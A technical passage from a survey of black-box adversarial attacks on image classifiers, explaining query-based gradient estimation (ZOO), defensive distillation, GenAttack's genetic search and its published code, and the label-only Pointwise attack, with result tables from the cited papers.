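Each query returns the scores for all classes, so flipping one pixel shows its effect on every class. A full map of a 784-pixel image takes 785 queries, one for the unchanged image and one for each flipped pixel. With ten classes, these queries fill all 7,840 entries that JSMA would otherwise compute from the weights. The attacker can then score any pair of pixels by adding their effects, with no further queries, though flipping both together may have a different effect from the sum.

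The measured effect can be a better guide than the derivative, because a query with the flipped pixel measures the change the attack will make, while the derivative describes only a tiny change. In the small AND network from the previous section, the derivative is close to zero when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, but setting the second input to 1 raises the output from near 0 to near 1.

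This gives an estimate of how many queries a whole attack needs. M-JSMA, the untargeted version by Wiyatno and Xu, changed 14.9 pixels on average on greyscale MNIST. If an attack with measured effects also needs about 15 pixels on black-and-white digits, changing two at a time takes eight steps. Each step needs a new map, so the attack needs $8 \times 785 = 6{,}280$ queries, or roughly 6,000. For a chosen target class, the original JSMA's average of 32 pixels would mean 16 maps and about 12,500 queries. Both totals are calculated from the pixel counts and have not been measured here.

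By this estimate, a substitute that takes 2,000 queries to train requires fewer queries in total than measuring the derivatives, even for a single image, and the gap grows with each additional image. Measuring the derivatives requires smaller changes to the image and succeeds more often, because the adversarial examples don't have to transfer from a substitute to the target.

Grey and colour values can move both up and down, so attackers usually measure on both sides of the current value:

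$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to measure, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ selects feature $i$. This two-sided estimate is more accurate than a one-sided one but takes two queries per feature. One set of derivatives takes 1,568 queries for a greyscale MNIST image and 536,406 for a 299-by-299 colour photograph, and an attack may need hundreds of sets.

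### Avoiding the full set of derivatives

ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization", gets around this cost by never measuring the full set. It adapts Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and minimises

$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left\{\max_{i \neq t} \log F_i(x) - \log F_t(x),\ 0\right\}$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original $x_0$. The second falls to zero once the target class $t$ has the highest score. $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 values, measures their derivatives with 256 queries and updates those values immediately.

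For large images, Chen and colleagues added three more ways to reduce the work. ZOO searches for a small noise image, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so it adjusts 3,072 values instead of 268,203. If progress stalls, it moves to a finer noise image. It also samples more often from regions where earlier changes were large, which tend to lie near the main object.

On ImageNet, ZOO's untargeted attacks ran for at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than one full set of derivatives would take. They succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Targeted attacks can take far more queries. The researchers chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to get it classified as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement of the noise image, it had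 not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, measure features in groups instead. They divide the features at random into groups of $k$, move all the features in a group together, and give each of them the average effect:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2 \delta k}$$

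The vector $v$ is 1 for features in the group and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ is the step. An MNIST image has 98 groups of eight, so each set of estimates takes 196 queries instead of 1,568. Over 40 steps, the total falls from 62,720 queries to about 8,000. Untargeted success fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 100% to 99.0% on CIFAR-10, where the reduction in queries was similar. Targeted success on MNIST fell more, from 99.7% to 73.8%.

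Such rough estimates work over many steps because each step draws new random groups, so the errors partly average out. This cannot happen in a single-step attack. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the success rate of such an attack on MNIST fell from 93% to 63% when they used 112 groups of seven pixels instead of measuring each pixel separately.

Chen and colleagues point out that measured derivatives can, in principle, replace computed ones in any white-box attack. But these shortcuts suit attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. JSMA has to find the few individual features that matter most, and an average over a group of eight pixels doesn't show which of them produced the effect. Enlarging a 32-by-32 noise image has a similar problem, because changing one of its values alters a whole patch of the photograph. JSMA could still measure only some features at a time, as ZOO does,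 but it might miss the best ones.

### Recovering logits from scores

An attacker who measures probabilities can build the map for JSMA-F directly. As the first section showed, the attacker can also compute every difference between logits from full-precision probabilities, because $\log F_t(x) - \log F_j(x) = Z_t(x) - Z_j(x)$. Those differences are enough for ZOO and the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, but JSMA-Z needs the logits themselves, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

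For example, suppose that in a classifier with ten classes, one pixel raises the target's logit by 2 and leaves the other nine unchanged, while another raises the target's logit by 1 and lowers each of the others by 1. Both pixels increase the target's lead over every other class by 2, so they have the same effect on the probabilities. But JSMA-Z multiplies the target's rise by the combined fall of the others, which gives $2 \times 0 = 0$ for the first pixel and $1 \times 9 = 9$ for the second. An attacker who sees only the probabilities can't distinguish the two pixels with any number of queries. The attacker can still rank pixels by how much they raise the target's logit relative to the average logit, but this is a different attack from JSMA-Z.

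### Where the scores stop helping: defensive distillation

Even logit differences are recoverable only if the scores are precise enough. Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed, shows what happens when they are not. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at, say, $T = 100$, then trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Because training divides the second network's logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In use, it runs at $T = 1$, so the larger logits are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average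 of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

If the target class used to trail by 5 in logits, it now trails by about 500, and its probability is around $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer returns 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the logit difference is lost.

The derivatives of the probabilities vanish too:

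$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t \left( \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

If $F_t$ is 0, the expression is 0 for every pixel, so JSMA-F cannot rank the pixels. Wiyatno and Xu measured the effect on targeted attacks, using the easiest target class for each image and no limit on the number of changes.

| Targeted attack | MNIST, $T = 1$ | MNIST, $T = 100$ | CIFAR-10, $T = 1$ | CIFAR-10, $T = 100$ |
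|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, increasing pixels | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Logits, increasing pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logits, decreasing pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Distillation hides the derivatives from anyone who looks at the probabilities, but the network is still easy to fool. The logit attacks in the table use logits read from inside the network, so an attacker who sees only the probabilities cannot run these attacks.

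Carlini and Wagner had expected distillation to defeat JSMA on logits as well, because JSMA treats all classes as equally important and larger logits would magnify the effect of this. The table contradicts their expectation, probably because multiplying every logit by $T$ multiplies every pixel pair's score by $T^2$, which leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's own remedy was to divide the logits by $T$ before applying softmax. With that and two smaller changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. An attacker without the weights could do the same by dividing the logarithms of the classifier's output scores by $T$ and applying softmax again, provided the scores are exact and none is 0.

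*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* tried an attack based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Its loss started at infinity, so the team added a small constant to each probability. At $T = 5$, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time, and over 85% when the team also added random noise to the image at each step. At $T = 100$, it managed only about 35% even with noise. (The algorithm relies on an optimiser that needs gradients, and its description does not explain how to measure them from scores, so these rates do not indicate a query cost.)

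A substitute avoids the problem because labels stay informative however extreme the scores become. Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled digit classifiers with the fast gradient sign method. The attack failed when they computed gradients on the distilled network, but it succeeded at every distillation temperature they tested when they computed them on an ordinary substitute.

### Rounded scores

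A service can cause the same trouble by reporting fewer digits. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.998 and the target class 0.0004, and flipping one pixel triples the target's probability to 0.0012. The target's logit rises by about 1.1 relative to the true class's, which makes the pixel a strong candidate. But if the service reports only two decimals, it returns 1.00 and 0.00 both before and after the flip, so the measured effect is zero.

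Rounding loses the most information at the start of an attack, when the classifier is most confident. With two classes and a top score of 0.998, changing a pixel must narrow the logit gap by about 0.9 before the score, rounded to two decimals, drops from 1.00 to 0.99. When both classes are at 0.5, changing the gap by 0.04 is enough to alter the rounded score.

Rounding the scores causes larger errors in the estimated derivative when the step is small. ZOO uses a step of 0.0001, so if scores are rounded to two decimals, the estimate is either zero or at least $0.01 / 0.0002 = 50$ in size. Bhagoji and colleagues had a milder form of this problem even with unrounded probabilities, which often did not change when they moved a single pixel slightly. They needed a step of 1.0 for a loss based on probabilities, compared with 0.01 for one based on logit differences. Flipping a black-and-white pixel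 is already the largest possible step, which helps, but the attacker can increase it only by flipping several pixels at once.

Bhagoji and colleagues' attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time with full-precision probabilities, but none succeeded more than 28.0% of the time when the probabilities were rounded to two decimals. The researchers kept the attack settings unchanged, so an attack designed for rounded scores might do better.

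## GenAttack: a genetic search guided by class scores

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) presents a targeted, score-based attack with a limit on the L-infinity distance. The attack is a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection, in which a population of candidates reproduces, the better ones have more offspring, and random mutations add variation. It uses the classifier's scores only to compare altered images with each other, and it makes new images from the ones closest to the target class, without estimating derivatives.

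### One generation, step by step

The attacker sets the target class $t$, the L-infinity limit $\delta_{\max}$, the population size $N$, the mutation probability $\rho$ and the mutation range $\alpha$. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues used $N = 6$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$.

The attack starts with $N$ copies of the original image. In each copy, every pixel value has a probability $\rho$ of receiving random noise between $-\alpha\,\delta_{\max}$ and $\alpha\,\delta_{\max}$. On MNIST, where the limit is 0.3, this changes about 39 of the 784 pixels in each copy. Every generation then repeats the same steps:

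1. Query each image $x$ and compute its fitness, $\log F_t(x) - \log \max_{c \neq t} F_c(x)$.
2. Stop if the classifier gives the fittest image the target label.
3. Copy the fittest image, called the elite member, unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other $N - 1$ places, draw two parents at random, with fitter images more likely to be drawn.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other. This is the crossover.
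6. Mutate the child by adding noise to each value with probability $\rho$, as at the start.
7. Clip the child, moving any value that is more than $\delta_{\max}$ from the original back to the limit.

The logarithms in the fitness matter most early on, when the target's probability is close to zero. Raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 increases the fitness by about 0.69, the same as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, as long as the leading class's probability hardly changes. With raw probabilities, the first gain would be a hundred times smaller than the second. Step 3 ensures that the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next.

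A larger population explores more options per generation, but each new image requires a query. Alzantot and colleagues tried several population sizes on 20 images and settled on six as a compromise between the number of generations and the total number of queries.

The algorithm doesn't limit how many pixels change. After 60 rounds of mutation with $\rho = 0.05$, about 95% of an image's pixels would have received noise at least once. GenAttack, unlike JSMA, therefore suits an attacker who cares more about keeping the changes faint than about changing few pixels.

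### The crossover rule in the paper and in the code

According to the paper, the first parent supplies each pixel value with probability

$$\frac{\text{fitness}_1}{\text{fitness}_1 + \text{fitness}_2}$$

Dividing a child's pixels between two parents in proportion to their fitnesses works when the fitnesses are positive, but GenAttack's are negative for the whole search. An image's fitness rises above zero only when the target class has the highest score, and the attack then stops. If two parents have fitnesses of −1 and −9, the fitter parent's share is $-1/(-1-9) = 0.1$, so the worse parent supplies 90% of the child's pixels. Choosing parents by dividing each fitness by the total would also favor the less fit ones.

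The published code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), avoids this problem. It computes a slightly different fitness, the log-odds of the target class, which compares the target with all the other classes together:

$$L(x) = \log \frac{F_t(x)}{1 - F_t(x)}$$

Log-odds are also negative until the target's probability passes one half, so the printed rule would fail here too. But the code first converts the fitnesses into selection probabilities with a softmax at temperature $T$, which are always positive:

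$$P_i = \frac{e^{L(x_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{L(x_j)/T}}$$

It draws the parents with these probabilities and uses the same probabilities in the crossover, so the first parent's share is $P_1/(P_1 + P_2)$. The fitter parent always gets the larger share. With fitnesses of −1 and −9 and the code's default temperature of 0.1, the fitter parent supplies practically every pixel.

This temperature makes selection strongly favor images with higher odds. Since $L$ is a logarithm, $e^{L/0.1}$ is the odds raised to the tenth power, so an image with twice the odds of another is 1,024 times as likely to become a parent. If one of six images has twice the odds of each of the others, it fills both parent slots in about 99% of draws, and crossover then changes nothing because the parents are identical. In effect, the search makes five mutated copies of the best image and keeps the best result. Crossover matters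 only when several images have similar odds. For example, an image with 5% better odds than another is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn.

The code also differs in that it clips the image it sends to the classifier but not the stored noise. Noise on one pixel can therefore build up beyond the limit, and later mutations of that pixel have no effect until they bring the noise back within the limit.

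Huawei's version, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), also uses selection probabilities for the crossover, but its fitness is the target class's probability minus the sum of the other classes' probabilities. If the target has a probability of 0.001 in one image and 0.0001 in another, the better image is only 0.6% more likely to become a parent at the default temperature of 0.3. With log-odds at the same temperature, it would be over 2,000 times as likely. Huawei's version therefore selects almost at random until the target's probability becomes substantial, although it still preserves the best image. It also applies the L-infinity limit only to the starting noise, so later mutations can add up to a larger change. Because of these differences, its results are not a fair test of GenAttack.

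### Two savings for large images

A 299-by-299 colour photograph has 268,203 values, too many for a population of six to explore efficiently. The version of the paper published in 2019 adds two ways to reduce the number of queries.

The first, as in ZOO, is to search for a smaller noise image and enlarge it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{orig}} + S(e_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $e_{\text{adv}}$ is a 96-by-96 colour noise image and $S$ is bilinear resizing, which fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring ones. This reduces the number of values to search over to 27,648, about a tenth of the original number.

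The other saving is to shrink the mutations when the search stalls. If $n$ is the number of stalls so far, the attack sets

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\ 0.5 \times 0.9^n), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\ 0.4 \times 0.9^n)$$

A stall is 100 consecutive generations without improvement in the best fitness. At the start, half of the noise values mutate in every child, by up to 0.02 each when the limit is 0.05. These large, frequent mutations help the search progress quickly at first, but later they tend to spoil a good image. The mutation range reaches its minimum after 10 stalls and the mutation probability after 16. Sixteen stalls take at least 1,600 generations, so many attacks succeed before then.

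In the code, progress means a smaller gap between the target's probability and the highest probability of any class. The code treats the search as stalled after 300 generations without progress while that gap is 0.4 or more, and after 100 once it is smaller. It also mutates every noise value during the first ten generations.

Alzantot's instructions for the code include an example in which GenAttack makes the classifier label an image of a squirrel as a parking meter. This took 74,171 queries without the two query-saving techniques and 11,696 with them. Across the 100 test images, the median number of queries fell from 97,493 to 11,081. Both comparisons switch the two techniques on together, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

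### Results against ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, which measures derivatives a few pixels at a time, on the same networks used in the ZOO paper. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target class for each image. GenAttack could use up to 100,000 queries per image on the smaller datasets and a million on ImageNet.

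| Dataset | L-infinity limit | ZOO success rate | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success rate | GenAttack median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

By these figures, GenAttack needed about 2,100 times fewer queries on MNIST, 2,600 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 240 times fewer on ImageNet. Even without the two query-saving techniques, it succeeded on all the ImageNet images.

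The medians cover only successful attacks, which makes ZOO look better on ImageNet than it was. ZOO failed on 82 of the 100 images, so its median describes only the other 18. A median over all 100 images would be higher than ZOO's query limit, because more than half of the attacks never succeeded.

The distance limit also favours GenAttack in this comparison. The researchers set GenAttack's L-infinity limit to the average L-infinity distance of ZOO's successful images, but ZOO tries to minimise L2 distance. GenAttack could therefore change every pixel by the full limit, while ZOO was trying to keep the total change small.

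GenAttack stops at its first success within the limit. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes ZOO as quickly finding an adversarial image with a large change, then using more queries to reduce that change. If ZOO's query count covers this second stage, it includes work that GenAttack doesn't do.

Published query counts for ZOO vary widely. *POBA-GA* (2019), which introduces another genetic attack, lists 9,250 queries for ZOO on MNIST, 4,324 on CIFAR-10 and 264,170 on the ImageNet network Inception-v3. The counts in the GenAttack paper are about 230, 480 and 10 times higher, respectively. Differences in the attack's goal and stopping rule can produce such gaps, so the 2,000-fold advantage on small images is not a general measure of GenAttack's efficiency.

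### From queries to generations

With six images in the population, each generation after the first needs only five new queries, because the classifier has already scored the elite member. The code therefore counts

$$\text{queries} = \text{generations} \times (N - 1) + 1$$

The ImageNet median of 11,081 queries corresponds to exactly 2,216 generations. Without the savings, the median is about 19,500 generations. The same formula gives about 199 generations for MNIST and 161 for CIFAR-10.

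However, this formula can't have produced the reported CIFAR-10 median of 804 with a population of six. It gives only numbers that end in 1 or 6, and because there were 965 successful attacks, an odd number, the median is the count from one of them. The researchers may have counted all six images in every generation on the smaller datasets, which would make 996 queries exactly 166 generations and 804 exactly 134. Huawei's version also counts every image, which adds about 20% to the query count of an identical run.

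The settings are also uncertain. The paper uses a population of six for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a mutation probability of 0.05 for MNIST, but Alzantot's instructions use four and 0.30. Running the published commands therefore doesn't repeat the experiment as the paper describes it.

### Two rivals that estimate gradients

In 2018, two other attacks were also reducing ZOO's query counts, but by estimating gradients more cheaply.

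AutoZOOM nudges the whole image in a few random directions, as in the formula in the first section. According to *POBA-GA*, it adapts the number of directions to balance the number of queries against the error of the estimate. It also searches for a small noise image, which it enlarges with bilinear resizing or with the decoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. AutoZOOM inspired GenAttack's smaller noise grid.

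The other attack is the full-score version by Ilyas and colleagues, which uses natural evolution strategies. It draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ and queries the image on both sides along each one:

$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ F_t(x + \sigma u_i) - F_t(x - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i$$

The estimate adds directions that raise the target's score and subtracts those that lower it. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the result estimates the gradient of the expected score over points around the image, rather than the gradient at the image itself. Each estimate takes $2n$ queries, however many pixels the image has. The attack then moves the image a step along $g$, clips it to the L-infinity limit and repeats. Despite its name, the attack has no crossover and updates a single image instead of keeping a population from one step to the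 next.

Alzantot and colleagues compared all three attacks on Inception-v3, counting queries up to the first success.

| Attack | Median queries | L2 distance per pixel | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.00023 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.00081 | 0.75 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 14,737 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

GenAttack used 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM and 25% fewer than the evolution-strategies attack. The 25% lead is uncertain because Ilyas and colleagues, in their own test of the evolution-strategies attack with the same network and limit, needed a median of only 11,550 queries. GenAttack's median is only 4% lower than that, and it comes from 100 images, while theirs comes from 1,000.

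AutoZOOM's first successful images had much larger changes, with an L-infinity distance 15 times GenAttack's limit. AutoZOOM can reduce the change afterwards, but this takes more queries. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) measured how many queries AutoZOOM needed to match the L2 distance of the paper's own attack. The average was 1,821 on MNIST, 1,639 on CIFAR-10 and 43,547 on ImageNet. *POBA-GA* lists 4,051 queries for AutoZOOM on Inception-v3. Because the last two figures differ by a factor of more than ten, a difference of 15% is weak evidence about which method is better.

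### Tests on defended classifiers

Alzantot and colleagues also tested GenAttack against defences that had worked well against earlier attacks. One was ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial images made on other models to the training data. This protects mainly against attacks that transfer from a substitute model. GenAttack queries the target directly and still succeeded on 95% of the same 100 ImageNet images, compared with 100% on the ordinary network. Its median query count roughly doubled, from 11,081 to 21,966. ZOO's success rate fell from 18% to 6%.

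The other defences alter each image before it reaches the classifier. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest.

| Defence | L-infinity limit | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 median queries | ImageNet success rate | ImageNet median queries |
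|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 | not tested | not tested |

On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression. Both defences can remove the tiny changes that ZOO uses to estimate derivatives, so the scores stay the same and the estimated derivative is zero. GenAttack's mutations are larger, so the defences are less likely to remove them. GenAttack can also continue when many mutations have no effect, because it only needs some of the new images to score better than others.

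GenAttack's results against JPEG compression and total variance minimisation are weaker than they look, because the attack could change each pixel three times as much as in the undefended tests. Even so, JPEG compression more than quadrupled the median number of queries on CIFAR-10.

Total variance minimisation also chooses pixels at random, so the same image gets different scores each time and might appear fit by luck. GenAttack therefore queried every image 32 times and averaged the fitness. The attack took a median of 5,888 evaluations, or 188,416 queries, about 234 times as many as for the undefended network. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row.

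This defence also reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 80% to 40% when the classifier had not been retrained on transformed images.

### How later attacks compare

All these GenAttack results date from 2018 and 2019, and many faster attacks have appeared since. GenAttack is hard to compare with them because most later comparisons use untargeted attacks, which are much easier. *CorrAttack* (2020) reports that, on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, ZOO succeeded on 63.68% of images in untargeted attacks but on only 0.80% in targeted ones. This also confirms that ZOO is a weak baseline for targeted attacks on large images.

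Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed 20 attacks from 2019 onwards, so they did not cover GenAttack. They complain that papers on new attacks often skip comparisons with other leading methods. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, left GenAttack out of their experiments because it is targeted and their own attack is not. They also criticise it for choosing parents in proportion to fitness, a method that has known problems and is now less common. This criticism applies more to the description in the GenAttack paper than to the code, which uses a softmax.

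New score-based attacks with an L-infinity limit are now usually compared with Square Attack, from 2019, which modifies a single image rather than a population. As Mahmood and Rathbun explain, it first covers the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that change each colour value by the full limit, up or down. It then repeatedly proposes a square at a random position, also changed by the full limit, and keeps the square only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. Each proposal takes one query.

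Square Attack gains an advantage by searching only the largest allowed changes. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that attacks mostly succeed even with this restriction, which the earlier Parsimonious method also uses. GenAttack instead draws its noise from the whole range, including many small values that hardly affect the scores. Square Attack's square-shaped changes also work well against convolutional networks, which process an image in small square patches.

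Recent results for Square Attack are strong:

- *RobustBlack* (2024) credits it with 1.8 to 3 times better query efficiency on ImageNet than the best methods before it.
- *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports failure rates of 0.3% or less for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.
- *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports 100% success on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with averages of 887, 471 and 2,209 iterations, although Square Attack changed the images more than the paper's own method did.

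Genetic search can match Square Attack if it uses the same kinds of changes. QuEry Attack, by Lapid and colleagues, starts with vertical stripes and uses squares as mutations. It chooses each parent by taking the best of a few randomly picked images. The table shows untargeted results on 200 ImageNet images per network, with an L-infinity limit of 6/255, or about 0.024.

| Network | QuEry Attack success rate | QuEry Attack median queries | Square Attack success rate | Square Attack median queries |
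|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| VGG-16-BN | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

The two attacks perform almost equally, which suggests that the stripes and squares they share matter more than whether the search uses a population. Lapid and colleagues tested AdversarialPSO, which uses a different population-based search, and list a 95% success rate and a median of 285 queries. But they give the same figures for all three networks, so these may come from a single test.

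*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared seven general-purpose optimisers with default settings on the same untargeted task, without stripes or squares. Each ran for up to 500 generations of 500 images. A plain genetic algorithm and SHADE, a self-adjusting method that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, best combined high success with small changes. With an L-infinity limit of 0.2 and a small penalty on the L2 distance, the genetic algorithm fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 97.4% of images, compared with 89.6% for SHADE and 53.3% for the weakest method.

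That supports Alzantot and colleagues' choice of a genetic algorithm, but the limit is four times the one they used on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 0.1, the same algorithm succeeded on only 61.0% of images. The study describes GenAttack but does not rerun it. The study's query counts are also doubtful, because many methods average exactly 1.0 "queries" before the first success, which is implausible unless the column counts whole generations of 500.

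Square Attack's lead in untargeted tests may not carry over to targeted attacks, which are GenAttack's task. *RobustBlack* warns that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks compared with methods that follow a gradient. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* found that the evolution-strategies attack by Ilyas and colleagues did especially well in targeted attacks, and suggests that a gradient makes it easier to find the direction towards the target class. GenAttack performed about as well as that attack in 2019, so it may be more competitive for targeted attacks than the untargeted rankings imply.

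## The Pointwise attack: adding noise, then undoing every change that is not needed

GenAttack needs class scores to tell which of its images are closest to success. The Pointwise attack needs only the predicted label, and it tries to change as few pixels as possible. Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018), where they called it PixelWise. They wanted to test their new defence, which classifies an image by running a search and therefore has no gradients to compute. Label-only attacks don't use gradients, so they can still be run on this model and on defences that hide their gradients.

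### Resetting one pixel at a time

The attack has three steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and increase it until the classifier gives a wrong label.
2. Go through the changed pixels in random order. Set each one back to its original value and query the image. If the label is still wrong, keep the reset. If the correct label returns, put the noise back.
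3. Repeat step 2 until a whole pass resets nothing.

Suppose the noise has changed four pixels with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the label is wrong whenever the weights of the changed pixels add up to at least 4. The total starts at 8. If the attack happens to try the weight-4 pixel first, it proceeds like this:

| Query | Pixel reset | Total after the reset | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
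| 1 | weight 4 | 4 | wrong | keep the reset |
| 2 | weight 2 | 2 | correct | put the noise back |
| 3 | weight 1 | 3 | correct | put the noise back |
| 4 | weight 1 | 3 | correct | put the noise back |
| 5 to 7 | the same three again | 2, 3, 3 | correct | put the noise back |

After seven queries, three changed pixels remain, although the weight-4 pixel would have been enough on its own. The attack stops there because it never adds a pixel back.

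Every other first choice leads to the best answer, in which only one pixel is changed. Once the attack has reset a pixel of weight 2 or 1, the total is at most 7, so resetting the weight-4 pixel would bring back the correct label. The attack therefore keeps that pixel's change and resets the other three. If it tries the pixels in random order, it finds this one-pixel solution three times out of four.

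Running the attack several times and keeping the smallest change makes a bad result much less likely. Schott and colleagues label their published results "10x", presumably because they ran the attack ten times on each image. In this example, ten independent orders would all miss the one-pixel solution about once in a million times. Each run also draws new noise, which helps because the attack can only use pixels that the noise changed.

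The second pass undoes no further changes in the example because the weights simply add up. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so a change that the attack had to keep in one pass may be unnecessary in the next.

According to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), most black-box L0 attacks either start with a few changed pixels and add more, or start with a successful change and reduce it. Pointwise takes the second approach, as does Carlini and Wagner's white-box L0 attack. Unlike that attack, Pointwise picks the pixels to restore at random instead of by gradients, and it never adjusts the remaining pixels to compensate.

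### Results on MNIST

Schott and colleagues compared several kinds of digit classifier. One was a plain convolutional network, and another, the binarised network, first rounded every pixel to black or white. A third, from Madry and colleagues, was trained on adversarial images with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. This method, adversarial training, was the strongest known defence at the time.

The team's own defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses a separate model for each digit, trained to generate images of that digit. To classify an image, ABS searches for the closest match each model can produce and compares how well the models explain the image. The team tested ABS with and without binarisation.

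In the published results, the Pointwise attack changed a median of 9 pixels on the plain network, 11 on the binarised network, 4 on the adversarially trained one, and 22 and 36.5 on the two ABS models. If the attack could change at most 12 pixels, the first three networks would therefore classify at most half of the images correctly, and the ABS models at least half.

The first version of the paper gives slightly different figures and compares them with those for salt-and-pepper noise alone. It reports distances as a share of the 784 pixels, converted here to whole pixels. Accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right when the attack may change up to 2% of the pixels (15 pixels).

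| Classifier | Noise alone, median pixels | Noise alone, accuracy | Pointwise, median pixels | Pointwise, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 45 | 87% | 11 | 31% |
| Binarised network | 53 | 85% | 15 | 48% |
| Adversarially trained network | 18 | 56% | 6 | 10% |
| Nearest neighbour | 173 | 93% | 17 | 54% |
| ABS without binarisation | 188 | 98% | 29 | 79% |
| ABS with binarisation | 192 | 98% | 27 | 77% |

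Resetting pixels removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the noise. It also changed the ranking of the defences. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, looked almost as robust as ABS under random noise, but its robustness was much closer to the binarised network's under the Pointwise attack.

The published medians for the plain, binarised and adversarially trained networks are all lower than those in the first version, as expected with ten runs per image. But one ABS model's median rose, so the models probably changed between versions too.

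All these medians are upper limits on the number of pixels an attacker needs. Schott and colleagues warn that a classifier can look robust because the attack is weak.

### What the attack revealed about an L-infinity defence

In the first version of the paper, the adversarially trained network kept at least 95% accuracy under every attack that stayed within its L-infinity limit of 0.3, while a standard white-box attack reduced the plain network to 0%. But the adversarially trained network was the easiest of all the classifiers to fool by completely changing a few pixels. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, the published version, states in its abstract that this defence has lower L0 robustness than undefended networks.

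The noise results support this conclusion. Random noise involves no search for weak pixels, but it fooled the adversarially trained network with a median of 18 changed pixels, compared with 45 for the plain network. The weakness is therefore not limited to the Pointwise attack.

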